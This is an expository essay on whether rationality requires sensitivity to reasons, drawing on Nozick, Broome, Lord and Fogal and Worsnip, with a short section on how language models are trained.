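# Sensitivity to reasons: whether rationality requires it, and whether it can be produced in non-human systems

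## What are reasons, norms and rationality?

In the philosophy of rationality, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against believing, intending or doing something. Dark clouds are a reason to expect rain and to take an umbrella. Sensitivity to reasons, or reasons-responsiveness, is the capacity to form and change one's attitudes and actions because of the reasons for and against them. Philosophers disagree about whether being rational consists in exercising this capacity or in something less demanding, such as keeping one's beliefs consistent. People now build machines that answer questions and carry out tasks, so it is also worth asking whether anything other than a human can have this capacity, and how it might acquire it.

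Plato and Aristotle wrote about people who act in the light of reasons, and David Hume and Immanuel Kant held opposing views on how far the faculty of reason can guide conduct. Over the past sixty years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), discussion has moved from that faculty to reasons in the plural. The English word "reason" covers both, which causes confusion. Broome (2021), in *Rationality versus normativity*, finds both senses in the *Ancrene Riwle*, a Middle English book of about 1225, where "reason" most often means an explanation. Hume later wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. Some philosophers have called the remark silly or grotesque because they took him to mean that nothing counts against the preference, but Broome reads him as talking about the faculty.

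### Reasons

A patient has a sore throat, and a swab has shown streptococcus, a bacterium that penicillin kills. Imagine three doctors who each prescribe penicillin, the right drug for this patient. The first reads the swab result and prescribes penicillin because of it. The second never looks at the result and prescribes it on a hunch that the cause is streptococcus, which happens to be right. The third has given penicillin to everyone with a sore throat for twenty years, and she writes the prescription before considering anything.

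A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action. If a patient's swab shows streptococcus, that is a normative reason to prescribe penicillin, whichever doctor is on duty. A normative reason need not be decisive. If the patient is allergic to penicillin, that is a normative reason against prescribing it, and what the doctor ought to do depends on how the reasons weigh against each other.

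A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone in fact believes or acts. For the doctor who reads the result, the same fact favours the prescription and moves her to write it. But a person's motivating reason can differ from the normative reasons, the facts that favour the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Chancellor taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which favours it, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. She then does what the normative reasons favour, but her motivating reason is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to do it.

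Some reasons only explain why something happened. Frost may be the reason a pipe burst, but a pipe has no motives. People's actions can be explained this way too. Twenty years of routine explain why the doctor of habit prescribed penicillin, but the routine does not favour the drug, and she did not treat it as doing so. The encyclopedia illustrates all the distinctions with Shakespeare's Othello. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates him to kill her, the fact that he believes in it explains the killing, and nothing favours the killing, since she is faithful.

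A doctor who prescribes out of habit may not have a motivating reason at all. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios, who sees nothing to be said for turning them on. He seems not to act for a reason, and the same is true of the doctor if she sees nothing to be said for what she routinely does. But she can act quickly and still act for a reason. An experienced doctor can glance at a swab result and write the prescription without deliberating, and still write it because of the result. If a colleague asks her why, she can cite the result, which places her in what Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, the order of justifying and being able to justify what one says.

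The lucky doctor is harder to classify. She acts on her true belief that the patient has streptococcus, but the fact itself is not connected to her action. John Hyman gives the example of a gambler who bets heavily on a horse called Pegasus because of a hunch. Even if Pegasus wins, the fact that he would win did not guide the bet. Good evidence does not always supply the connection either. Someone might leave for an appointment because a clock shows five, when it really is five but the clock has stopped. A doctor who picks up another patient's swab result, which happens to read the same, is in a similar position. Hyman and several others conclude that a fact can guide only those who know it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes counterexamples from Dustin Locke, and the question remains open. When someone holds an attitude or acts for a reason, philosophers call the relation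 between the attitude or action and that reason "basing". The doctor who reads the result bases her prescription on it.

### Reasons out of reach

Suppose the laboratory swapped two swabs, so the printout shows streptococcus but the patient has a virus, against which penicillin is useless. Given all the facts, the doctor should not prescribe penicillin. But it would not be foolish of her to trust the printout and prescribe it.

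*Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip, 2021) sorts out such cases with two versions of an example from Bernard Williams, in which you want a drink and mistake a glass of petrol for gin and tonic. In the first version, the petrol looks and smells like gin and tonic, and a barman served it to you when you ordered one. In the second, it looks and smells like petrol and is in a mechanic's garage, but you still believe it is gin and tonic. What your reasons support depends on which body of information we measure them against.

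| Reasons relative to | Disguised petrol | Obvious petrol |
|---|---|---|
| the facts | refrain | refrain |
| your evidence | drink | refrain |
| your beliefs | drink | drink |

The middle row separates an understandable mistake from a foolish one. It also shows where the idea of a possessed reason is useful. A possessed reason is a normative reason that the agent knows, or that her evidence puts her in a position to know. The doctor with the swapped swab possesses the fact that the printout shows streptococcus, but not the fact that the laboratory mixed up the samples, though the mix-up is a strong reason against the drug.

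In this version of the story, the claim that the patient has streptococcus is false, so it cannot be a normative reason. Derek Parfit calls such a consideration an "apparent reason", which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes as a falsehood that an agent believes and treats as a normative reason. Apparent reasons can arise from excellent evidence, as with the swapped swab, or from none, as with the petrol in the garage.

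Philosophers disagree about how much unpossessed reasons matter. In an example of Judith Thomson's, flipping the light switch when you get home will, by a freak coincidence, burn your neighbour badly. Thomson holds that you ought not to flip it. Perspectivists reply that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if it falls within your perspective, so this one doesn't count against flipping the switch, since nobody could have foreseen it. Other philosophers accept both verdicts, taking Thomson's to be about what you ought to do given all the facts and the perspectivists' to be about what you ought to do given what you know.

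### Norms

A norm is a standard by which beliefs or actions can be correct or incorrect. Some norms are local conventions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people meeting a stranger shake hands in Britain but kiss both cheeks in some other countries. The British convention is itself a reason to shake hands in Britain. Other norms seem to be part of the nature of an attitude, such as belief. A belief is correct only if it is true, so someone who falsely believes that she is head chef at a French restaurant makes a mistake, while someone who only imagines it does not.

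A norm is different from a reason. Broome describes a man who wears a tie on weekdays because he grew up with that rule. The rule guides him when he carefully puts on his tie each morning, and it sets a standard that he would fall short of if he went out with an open collar. It does not follow that he ought to wear a tie or has any reason to, and he may never have asked himself whether he does. Philosophers use "normative" both for whatever involves a standard of correctness and for whatever involves a reason or an ought, and the tie rule is normative only in the first sense.

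The man with the tie follows his rule, but many things conform to a rule without following it. A falling stone accelerates at a steady rate, which could be stated as a rule, but a stone that fell more slowly would not have made an error. Physicists would look for air resistance or, failing that, correct their law. A thermostat comes closer to following a rule because it can fail to meet a standard. If it doesn't switch the heating on when the room drops below eighteen degrees, it has malfunctioned. But only its makers and owners hold it to that standard. The thermostat does nothing to keep to the rule beyond the switching itself, and it doesn't understand the rule as something it could get wrong.

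Following a norm means letting it guide what one does, while conforming to it means only doing what it prescribes. Suppose the hospital has a guideline to prescribe penicillin for confirmed streptococcus. All three doctors conform to it in this case. The doctor who reads the result may be following it. The doctor who prescribes out of habit is at best following a cruder rule of her own, which happens to prescribe the same drug for this patient but would also prescribe it for a patient with a virus.

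### Rationality and its absence

Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to go to medical school and believes she must take the entrance exam to do so, but does not intend to take it. We can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing anything else about her.

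Substantive rationality means having the attitudes that one's reasons support, and an outsider needs more information to judge it. Whether it is substantively rational for this person to aim at medical school depends on what she can know about her chances, the cost, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. If all her evidence suggests that she would fail and be miserable, the intention is substantively irrational even if the rest of her plans fit with it.

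Fogal and Worsnip argue that defying one's evidence and having incoherent beliefs are two separate failings. Their character Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but after several attempts he also believes that he himself cannot fly. His belief that he is Superman defies his evidence. His beliefs also contradict one another, which is a further fault, even though his evidence supports the belief that he cannot fly. Tom's brother Tim believes that he himself is Superman and can fly. Tim's beliefs are more coherent than Tom's but further from the evidence. Not everyone accepts this division. Broome, for one, would reserve the word "rational" for the mental property of coherence and use another term when talking about reasons.

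Instrumental rationality is the effective pursuit of whatever goals an agent has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that intending to press a certain button will do it. If he forms that intention, he has chosen an effective means to his goal. Whether he ought to form it depends on where reasons come from. He ought to if they derive from an agent's desires, but presumably not if they derive from what is valuable.

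Instrumental rationality overlaps with structural rationality, since intending the means one believes necessary is a form of coherence. Effectiveness requires more than coherence. Broome imagines a borrower who mails a book back to a friend and never learns that it was lost in the mail. Her mind is as coherent as it would have been had the book arrived, but her friend still doesn't have the book.

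Tom is irrational because standards of rationality apply to him and he falls short of them. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "arational" for things to which those standards do not apply, such as a toaster, even when it burns the toast. Stones and thermostats are presumably arational too. The contrast depends on what "rational" means. In a thin sense, which the paper calls deflationary, a machine is rational if it does what it is supposed to do, so a good toaster is rational. In the sense the paper calls representational, rationality concerns internal states that represent the world, such as beliefs, and whether behaviour arises from those states in the proper way. To show that something is irrational in this fuller sense, one must first show that it has such states and that the standards govern them.

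### Language models

It is not obvious which side of that line a language model falls on. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is roughly a word. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that these probabilities better match how the training texts continue. Most models that people talk to have had further training, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method, people rate the model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and they then adjust the first model's weights so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, raters can reward an answer for being helpful, concise or truthful, and not just for resembling the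 training text. The reward can also come from a fixed rule, such as a check that a sum is right, or from another model's assessment. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific assessment of that name, improvements in capability now come increasingly from refinements after the initial training. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning in ordinary words before they answer. Because each new token depends on those before it, these steps can affect the answer. But they may not describe what actually produced it, just as the lucky doctor's notes would not if she looked up the swab result afterwards and wrote that she had relied on it.

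### Two separate questions

Whether rationality requires sensitivity to reasons depends on what rationality is, and the question would arise even if there were no machines. It asks whether an agent could be fully rational if the considerations for and against its beliefs and actions made no difference to it as reasons. Whether such sensitivity can be produced in a non-human system is a separate question, about what evolution, upbringing or engineering can bring about and what would count as success. Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone who thinks rationality is only coherence can still wonder whether a machine could prescribe penicillin because of a swab result. If rationality is instead responding correctly to reasons, one may still believe that no machine will ever do so, or that some already do.

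## What did Robert Nozick claim about reasons and norms?

The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) argued in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that a belief is rational only if reasons support it and a reliable process produces it. In *Invariances* (2001) he proposed that evolution gave people a capacity to learn norms and follow them. So he thought that a rational believer must be sensitive to reasons and that a natural process could produce this sensitivity.

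### Reasons and reliability

A way of forming beliefs is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Reading swab results, for example, is fairly reliable. Nozick did not think reliability was enough to make a belief rational. The University of Vermont's course notes, *Summary of Chapter 3 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that she is seeing blue. She is almost certainly right, but it would be odd to call her belief rational, since she did not weigh anything for or against it. Reasons are not enough by themselves either. An astrologer can give a dozen reasons for a forecast, but that kind of reasoning does not lead to the truth.

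Nozick also required that the use of reasons explain why the beliefs are reliable. Suppose a doctor bases her diagnoses on her patients' star signs, but a colleague who has seen their swab results always steers her, without her noticing, to the right one. She has reasons, and her diagnoses are reliably true. But her beliefs are not rational on Nozick's account, because her colleague would steer her to the right diagnosis whatever reasons she used.

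In a 2002 review of *Invariances* in The New York Review of Books, Colin McGinn used a similar case against Nozick. In that book, Nozick called a belief objective if the process behind it is free of factors that lead away from the truth. McGinn imagined a scientist who has rigged a man's brain so that he believes whatever he wishes, and who gives him only wishes that fit the facts. The man's beliefs are reliably true, but they are still wishful thinking. McGinn concluded that a rational belief must also be formed because of good reasons. His case works against any definition that mentions only reliability, but not against the 1993 account, because the man's reliability comes from the scientist's choice of wishes, not from any use of reasons.

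Nozick held that a rational belief must come from a reliable process, but such a belief can still be false. For example, a doctor who doesn't know that a patient's swab was swapped may make the wrong diagnosis, even though she reasons in a way that usually gets diagnoses right. Nozick did not settle how reliable the process has to be.

### A network that corrects itself

Nozick claimed that believing something rationally requires trying to consider all the relevant reasons and nothing else. Some of these reasons count for the belief, some count against it, and others change how much weight another reason deserves. For example, learning that a laboratory has been mixing up samples weakens the support that a positive swab gives for believing a patient has streptococcus, but it isn't evidence that the patient is free of it.

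Nozick suggested that rationality may be more like the output of many processors running in parallel, each with its own weight, than the result of weighing reasons by rules of logic, one question at a time. When the output turns out to be wrong, the weights change. A doctor might give some weight to the swab, the fever and what the patient tells her. If one laboratory's positive results keep turning out to be mistaken, she gives them less weight. She may never be able to state the weights, but they reflect what she has learned about which reasons to trust.

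Correction also has to cover the standards someone judges by. Nozick gave the example of a firm in which nobody dislikes a certain group and everyone applies the hiring rules evenly, but whoever drew up the rules chose them so that no member of the group could qualify. Checking each decision against the rules would not uncover this bias, so someone has to ask why the firm has those rules and not others.

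This view allows some inconsistency. Suppose a historian believes every statement in her new book, but also believes that the book contains errors, because she knows all her earlier books did. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but if she gave up statements until the conflict disappeared, she would lose many true beliefs to get rid of a few false ones. Nozick thought that demanding full consistency may not be the best way to arrive at true beliefs, and that people can live with a known inconsistency if they limit the harm it does. Someone who equates rationality with coherence would have to say that the historian is not fully rational.

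### Two rules for belief

In Nozick's account, the weighing of reasons gives each candidate for belief a credibility value. He proposed calculating it with a modified version of Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. He then gave two rules for deciding what to believe:

- **The credibility rule:** do not believe a statement if some statement incompatible with it is more credible.
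- **The value rule:** believe a statement only if the expected value of believing it exceeds the expected value of not believing it.

The expected value of a choice is the average of what its possible outcomes are worth, weighted by how probable they are.

Suppose a hundred patients have sore throats, and each has exactly one of three illnesses. The numbers are invented, and the calculation uses the ordinary form of Bayes' theorem.

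| Illness | Patients | Positive swabs | Credibility after a positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptococcus | 30 | 27 | 27 in 34, about 79% |
| Common cold | 60 | 6 | 6 in 34, about 18% |
| Glandular fever | 10 | 1 | 1 in 34, about 3% |

Before the swab, a doctor should consider a cold the most likely diagnosis, at 60%. After a positive result, streptococcus is far more credible than a cold or glandular fever, so the credibility rule forbids her to believe either of those two diagnoses.

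Suppose the three figures had been 40%, 35% and 25%. Streptococcus would still be the most credible of the three, but the rule would forbid believing that the patient has it, because the incompatible statement that he does not would have a credibility of 60%. So if credibilities add up as probabilities do, the rule forbids any belief that is more likely to be false than true.

Whether the doctor should believe that the patient has streptococcus also depends on the consequences of being right or wrong. Suppose a true belief is worth 10, because she can treat him at once, and a false one is worth −20. Holding no belief and waiting for another test is worth 0. The expected value of believing is then 27/34 × 10 − 7/34 × 20, or about 3.8, which is above zero, so the value rule permits the belief. If the treatment is dangerous for this patient, so that a false belief is worth −50, the expected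 value falls to about −2.4 and she should wait. The swab supports streptococcus as strongly as before, but she now needs more support before she relies on it.

Nozick gave an everyday example of this. He was willing to believe, without any special thought, that none of the people he knew was a child abuser, but he was more careful when choosing a babysitter.

Both rules forbid beliefs but never require them. Nozick discussed a mother who hears overwhelming evidence at trial that her child has committed a terrible crime. Believing it might drive her to despair, so the value rule may forbid her to believe in the child's guilt. The credibility rule forbids her to believe in the child's innocence, because guilt is far more credible. She would then have to leave the question open, since her interests can rule out a belief but can't entitle her to a less credible one.

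Nozick gave two reasons why people cannot do without beliefs. To choose at all, a person has to believe that she faces a choice, with certain options and certain possible outcomes. And nobody can keep track of a probability for every statement, whereas believing some things outright leaves people with a manageable number of possibilities. These were his replies to what he called "radical Bayesianism", the position that a careful person could give each statement a probability and choose whatever has the highest expected value, without believing anything. On that view, the rules would be unnecessary.

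### What makes something a reason

This weighing can lead to the truth only if the considerations bear on what is true. The University of Vermont's *Summary of Chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality* describes two accounts of what makes one thing a reason to believe another. On the first, the mind simply recognises that one supports the other. On the second, the two are factually connected, whether or not anyone sees it.

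Nozick held that a consideration is a reason for a belief if it is factually connected to what is believed and also strikes us as making the belief credible. For example, small white spots inside the cheeks are an early sign of measles. Before doctors knew this, the spots were evidence that a child had measles, but on Nozick's account they were not yet a reason to believe it. He therefore used "reason" more narrowly than philosophers who call any fact that favours a belief a normative reason for it. His reasons are closer to possessed reasons, but he also required that the person see what the fact supports.

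Nozick argued that natural selection had made human reason conform to the world. This would explain why the things people take as support for a conclusion really do support it, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. Immanuel Kant had faced a similar puzzle about how the mind and the world come to agree, but he answered that the objects we experience conform to the mind.

Someone who sees several people fall ill after eating a certain red berry may generalize from these cases and infer that the next person to eat one will probably be ill too. If some of our ancestors found this inference compelling and others did not, those who did would have avoided the berries sooner and left more children, who inherited the tendency. After many generations, nearly everyone would find such inferences obvious without argument. The inference would have come to seem self-evident because the factual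 connection already existed.

Nozick regarded rationality and belief as adaptations to a world that changes in irregular ways, according to Publishers Weekly's summary of *The Nature of Rationality*. A creature that can form new beliefs for new reasons does not have to wait for its species to evolve. Selection could have given people a fixed fear of red berries without any reasoning, but that fear would not protect someone who moves to a place where the poisonous berries are white.

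An inference can seem self-evident without being quite right. Nozick compared such inferences to Euclid's geometry, which long seemed obvious and works well for building a house, though physicists have found that it does not describe space exactly. Natural selection can even favour error. An animal that flees at every rustle in the grass will usually be wrong about the danger, but it will escape when there is a leopard. So Nozick claimed only that what seems evident to us is true enough to have served our ancestors.

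Nozick used the same idea to explain why some philosophical problems have resisted solution. Philosophers still disagree about what justifies believing that the future will resemble the past, or that other people have minds. He suggested that evolution built these assumptions into us, and that our ability to reason did not develop in order to prove them. This may explain why people make the assumptions, but it cannot show that they are right to make them. Biologists who infer evolution from fossils and living species already assume that nature was regular in the past.

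### Principles as a test

If what strikes someone as a reason can mislead her, she needs a way to check it. Nozick had described one in his Princeton Tanner Lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (Nozick 1991), which he reworked for the opening of the 1993 book. He imagined a judge who wants to decide a case in a certain way. She first has to look for a general principle that gives this result and also gives the right results in most earlier cases and in obvious hypothetical ones. If she cannot find one, she should reconsider. Her judgment may be wrong, or she may not have been clever enough to find the principle, and there is no mechanical way to tell which.

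If someone finds a general principle that fits her judgment about a case, the judgment gains support from all the other cases that fit the principle. Nozick compared this with the difference between a scientific law and an accident. If every coin in someone's pocket happens to be a dime, it does not follow that another coin would have been a dime if it had been there. But we can infer from the law of falling bodies how an object now on a shelf would fall. Laws allow such inferences partly because they do not mention particular objects, places or dates. Nozick thought that moral principles may avoid proper names for the same reason, so that accepted judgments can support new ones.

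Comparing cases can also show that a reason is incomplete. Suppose a teacher wants to excuse a late essay because the student had flu. She then remembers another student with flu whose late essay she rightly refused to excuse, because he had been given two months to write it and fell ill the night before it was due. The full reason for excusing an essay must therefore be that the student had flu and had no other time to do the work.

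The same comparison helps to exclude irrelevant reasons. If the teacher is lenient because this student is charming, she can ask whether she would excuse every charming student, and will probably see that she would not. Nozick added that gathering all the relevant reasons may leave less room for irrelevant ones to influence a person.

The legal scholar Mark Tushnet argued that such a requirement doesn't constrain judges at all, because a judge who dislikes the result can always find some feature that distinguishes the new case from the old ones. Nozick replied that pointing out a difference only allows for a new judgment. To support it, the judge needs a plausible principle that explains why the difference matters, and such principles are hard to find. He conceded that more than one principle can fit the same cases, much as many curves can pass through the same points. Judges, like scientists,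 therefore need further standards, such as simplicity.

Nozick acknowledged that the method also assumes that reasons are general. Someone who thinks that the same consideration can favour an action in one case and count against it in another, without any principle that explains the change, has no grounds to trust the comparison.

### A capacity for "ought"

In *Invariances* Nozick turned from beliefs to conduct. He thought that ethics functions to coordinate people's actions to their mutual benefit, beyond what evolved desires already achieve. Parents hardly need ethics to make them feed their children, but two strangers who would both gain from a trade need something to keep each of them from cheating.

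Nozick worked out a technical meaning of "function" in his 1993 book. An effect is a function of a thing if a self-regulating mechanism produced or maintains the thing and has that effect as its goal. Natural selection can be such a mechanism, and so can a group of people. If hikers keep a flat rock clear because they eat lunch on it, the rock acquires the function of a picnic table, though nobody made it for that purpose.

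According to the University of Vermont's *Nozick on the genealogy of ethics*, Robert Nozick proposed that human beings have a "normativity module", an inherited disposition to follow rules and to attach "oughts" to things. He also proposed a module for conscious evaluation. We share pleasure, pain and desire with other animals, but these two capacities seem more distinctively human. They also affect each other. Someone can evaluate a norm she has always followed, find it harmful and adopt a new one, and her evaluations can put pressure on her desires.

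This kind of capacity helps people cooperate because a partner who knows she ought to keep a bargain may keep it even when she would gain by cheating. Nozick accordingly defined ethics as the weightiest principles or values about how to treat others, which can require us to act against our desires of the moment and do not depend mainly on the fear of punishment.

*Robert Nozick*, a description of *The Nature of Rationality* on the site 2think, lists learning, internalising and following norms among the abilities that evolution instilled. These abilities do not determine which norms a person will follow, so somebody has to supply the norms. In the book's fourth chapter, Nozick suggested that society, and not only the individual, may maintain rationality. Evolution may have disposed people to do as most others around them do unless they have a special reason not to, and to care what those others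 think of them. Taken together, these passages describe a child who is born able to be guided by norms and gets the norms themselves from the people around her. Not everyone agrees that the capacity itself is inborn.

Nozick thought that being guided by norms also takes self-consciousness. In *An Interview with Robert Nozick* (Sanchez, 2001), he said that it is "crucial to guiding one's behavior in an ethical way", or at least to guiding it by norms and principles. According to a blog post by Bates (2009) about the closing pages of *Invariances*, self-awareness lets people reflect on their own behaviour, which helps them act in accordance with norms of cooperation. Someone tempted to break a promise, for example, has to recognise that she would be breaking a promise before she can hold herself to a norm against it.

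Nozick also suggested that self-consciousness may have evolved because it made people capable of following norms. If so, the trait that many regard as the mark of being human exists for the sake of ethics, and he hoped that this would give ethics some authority over us. He put this as a conditional, and self-awareness might instead have spread because it helped people to plan or to deceive one another. The claim that guidance by norms requires self-consciousness does not depend on how self-consciousness evolved, and it would apply to any creature. Nozick wrote that it would not distress him to learn that chimpanzees, dolphins or "Alpha Centaurians" could be rational and self-conscious.

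### Hacking's objections

That remark comes from a dispute with the philosopher Ian Hacking, who reviewed *The Nature of Rationality* in the London Review of Books in 1994. Hacking accused Nozick of moving from "is" to "ought" by treating rationality as good because evolution had produced it. Nozick replied in a letter that he thought rationality was valuable, but not because it had evolved, and that it would be absurd to admire whatever evolution produces. His reply seems right, since nothing in his account of how people came to respond to reasons requires that the outcome be good.

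Hacking also thought the book implied that some people are closer to animals than others, since Nozick allowed that individuals may be rational to different degrees. Nozick answered that all human beings have crossed the same threshold, and he compared them to birds, which fly at different speeds without the slower ones being any closer to cats.

Hacking's doubts about the evolutionary story are harder to answer. Nozick had suggested that even conflicting intuitions about puzzles in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, might be adaptations. Hacking pointed out that in many cases no one had considered the principles involved until recently, and that Nozick gave no mechanism by which selection could have produced them. In a second letter, he wrote that rationality in Nozick's sense is not an inherited trait. He thought it was a social product, which people acquire from a culture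 that values it.

The disagreement is partly about what needs explaining. Natural selection could plausibly have favoured people who expected a berry to make them ill if it had made others ill, but it is much less likely to have favoured a view about how to maximise expected value. Nozick could accept this, since he thought that institutions help to maintain rationality. But if Hacking is right about the more demanding forms of reasoning, whether a creature can acquire them depends less on its ancestry than on whether anyone can teach it.

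### Why a function should bind anyone

Derek Parfit asked Nozick what difference it makes that something is the function of ethics, according to a passage of *Invariances* quoted in the Mises Institute's *Nozick on Morality and Evolution*. War and slavery also have functions, and those functions are bad. If cooperation is good, ethics is worth having because it promotes cooperation, and the fact that this is also its function seems to add nothing.

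Nozick replied that the function of promoting cooperation matters in combination with invariance, a feature that makes ethical principles effective. A principle is invariant if it stays the same when certain other things change. The Golden Rule, for example, applies in the same way if two people change places. Nozick regarded invariance as the mark of objective truth in physics as well, so in his view principles that promote cooperation and are also invariant come close to being objectively true.

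The Mises Institute article objects that a close-knit group that preyed on outsiders might also have done well in evolution. Its members could follow a rule that everyone should help their own group and attack strangers. This rule names no particular person or group, and each group could apply it to the others, so generality alone does not exclude it. Nozick did propose a principle that would exclude it. That principle requires the widest voluntary cooperation for mutual benefit and forbids forcing people into dealings that do not benefit them. But someone could accept his whole account of how ethics evolved and still ask why cooperation should extend to strangers.

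Nozick saw a difficulty in using evolution to justify norms. In a passage from *Invariances* that Stafforini reproduces, he noted that our moral intuitions fit the conditions of the hunter-gatherers among whom they evolved as rough guides to reproductive success. He asked why anyone who trusts the intuitions for that reason should not calculate reproductive success directly, which few people would consider a good way to decide what is right.

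Nozick also replied that critics ask too much of ethics. Believing the truth is a good policy in general, but some people would be better off with a false belief, such as a patient whose excessive optimism improves her chances of recovery. Nozick knew of no decisive argument that she must believe the truth anyway. If nobody can show that we must believe the truth in every case, he thought, it is unreasonable to demand proof that we must act ethically in every case. This reply weakens the objection to his ethics, but it also leaves him without a decisive argument that a person must respond to her evidence when she would be better off ignoring it.

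Sanchez tested the evolutionary argument by asking whether Swampman would have any reason to be moral. Swampman is an exact duplicate of a person, formed by chance and so without an evolutionary history. Nozick answered that Swampman would have the ordinary reasons anyone has in a society where people are bad at deceiving others and good at detecting hypocrites. He admitted that these reasons might not apply to someone on a desert island who could get away with wrongdoing.

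## Does rationality consist in responding correctly to reasons?

Nozick required a rational belief to be supported by reasons and to come from a reliable process. Errol Lord (2013) requires only reasons, and he applies this requirement to intentions and actions as well as beliefs. He holds that to be rational is to respond correctly to the normative reasons one possesses. Benjamin Kiesewetter defends a version of this view in *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness*. Broome thinks the view confuses two different properties, and Fogal and Worsnip think it is right about only one of two kinds of rationality.

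Lord thinks that reasons are what make a response rational, which is a stronger claim than that rational people always respond correctly to their reasons. If a traveller has read that it will rain where she is going, and nothing she knows counts against packing an umbrella, then rationality requires her to intend to pack one, and it does so because of the forecast. She must also form the intention because of the forecast. If she packs an umbrella only out of habit, like the doctor who prescribes penicillin that way, she has not responded to her reasons. Kiesewetter uses a simpler definition, on which people respond correctly if they do, believe and intend whatever their reasons require, though he expects the full account to be more complicated.

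Kiesewetter thinks the view explains things that its rivals leave unexplained. If the faculty of reason is the capacity to respond to reasons, it is no surprise that reasons apply to the creatures that have it. On Broome's account, Kiesewetter objects, the two senses of "reason" are no more closely related than the two senses of "bank". The view also explains why calling someone irrational is a criticism, since she has failed to do something her reasons required. If rationality were only coherence, someone would still have to show why people ought to be coherent, which Broome himself has found hard to do.

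In *Rationality and Responsibility*, Sebastian Schmidt develops the point about criticism. Someone with arachnophobia may fear a spider that she knows is harmless. Her fear is irrational, but we don't blame her for it. We might, however, blame her for refusing therapy. Schmidt thinks that mere incoherence can be a malfunction of the same sort. Philosophers who care about the authority of rationality are interested in failures that deserve blame, and he argues that these are more plausibly failures to respond to reasons. He acknowledges that even if we can blame only those who are able to respond to reasons, it does not follow that we blame them for failing to respond. He fills this gap by assuming, without defending it, that if a capacity makes someone responsible for keeping to a norm, then blame for breaking the norm rests on a failure of that capacity. This assumption is open to doubt.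 A driver is responsible for stopping at red lights partly because she can see them, but if she drives through one on purpose, we can blame her even though her eyesight has not failed.

### The contaminated fish

Lois orders fish at her favourite restaurant. It looks and smells as it should, and she eats it, but it contains salmonella. Broome published a case like this in 2007, and both Lord and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retell it. It supports the following argument:

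1. The salmonella is a decisive reason for Lois not to eat the fish.
2. Since she eats it, she does not do what her reasons require.
3. She is not irrational, because she has no idea that the salmonella is there.
4. So a person can be rational without responding correctly to her reasons.

Lord accepts the first and third steps. He answers that only possessed reasons bear on rationality, and that Lois does not possess this one because she is in no position to know about the salmonella. The facts she does know about the restaurant and the dish favour eating it, so she responds correctly to the reasons she possesses.

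Someone can be in a position to know something without having noticed it. Lord imagines himself reading a magazine at breakfast while his wife, ten feet away, tells him clearly that he has to pick up their son from school that day. He doesn't take it in and still believes that he doesn't have to go. Lord judges this belief irrational, so he must think that in this case he possesses a reason he never noticed.

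A second version of the fish case is harder for Lord. Just before Lois starts to eat, the waiter tells her that the fish contains salmonella. But a renowned food scientist once told her that salmonella is harmless to humans, so she eats the fish. She knows the fact that counts against eating it, yet she doesn't seem irrational. Lord therefore adds a second condition for possessing a fact as a reason, which is that the person must be disposed to treat it as one. This requires only a disposition to move from the fact to the action it favours, not a belief about reasons. Lord's four-year-old son has such a disposition when he eats his dinner because he won't get dessert otherwise, and so does Lord's dog when it paces around the sink because the food is underneath. The salmonella does not dispose Lois to leave the fish, so she does not possess that fact as a reason.

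Fogal and Worsnip object that this condition excuses too many people. Their character Lewis hears the same news from the waiter and eats his fish because he believes that bacteria are natural and therefore harmless. He has been ill from spoiled food before, and he knows that scientists consider some bacteria dangerous. Lewis seems irrational, unlike Lois. But neither is disposed to treat the salmonella as a reason to stop, so on Lord's account neither possesses that reason. Lord could try to fault Lewis's belief about bacteria instead. But if Lewis isn't disposed to treat his past illnesses as evidence either, he doesn't possess the reasons against that belief, and Lord cannot call it irrational.

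The problem is general. In *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), Lord described the second condition as knowing how to use a fact as a reason, which he took to include a disposition to do what the fact favours. If rationality requires only what possessed reasons require, then it never requires anyone to do something she is not disposed to do. Consider a flat-earther who takes the testimony of scientists as a sign of conspiracy and has no tendency to believe that the earth is round. On Lord's account he breaks no requirement, but Fogal and Worsnip think the missing tendency makes him more irrational. Lord replied that a person entirely without the tendency would be very strange. They answered that if even a faint tendency is enough, Lois probably has one too, so the condition no longer excuses her. Lord needs a standard that the flat-earther meets and Lois does not, and it is hard to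 see what that could be.

Lord treats the presence of salmonella as the whole reason not to eat, and the fact that salmonella is harmful as merely explaining why its presence is a reason. Both sides had shared this assumption, but Fogal and Worsnip suggest questioning it. If the two facts count against eating only when taken together, Lois lacks part of the reason, because her evidence indicates that salmonella is harmless, while Lewis has all of it. A defender of possessed reasons could then drop the second condition and still distinguish Lois from Lewis. But Fogal and Worsnip suspect that, if support comes from whole bodies of information, the idea of a single reason is less basic to rationality than Lord thinks.

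### Same mind, different reasons

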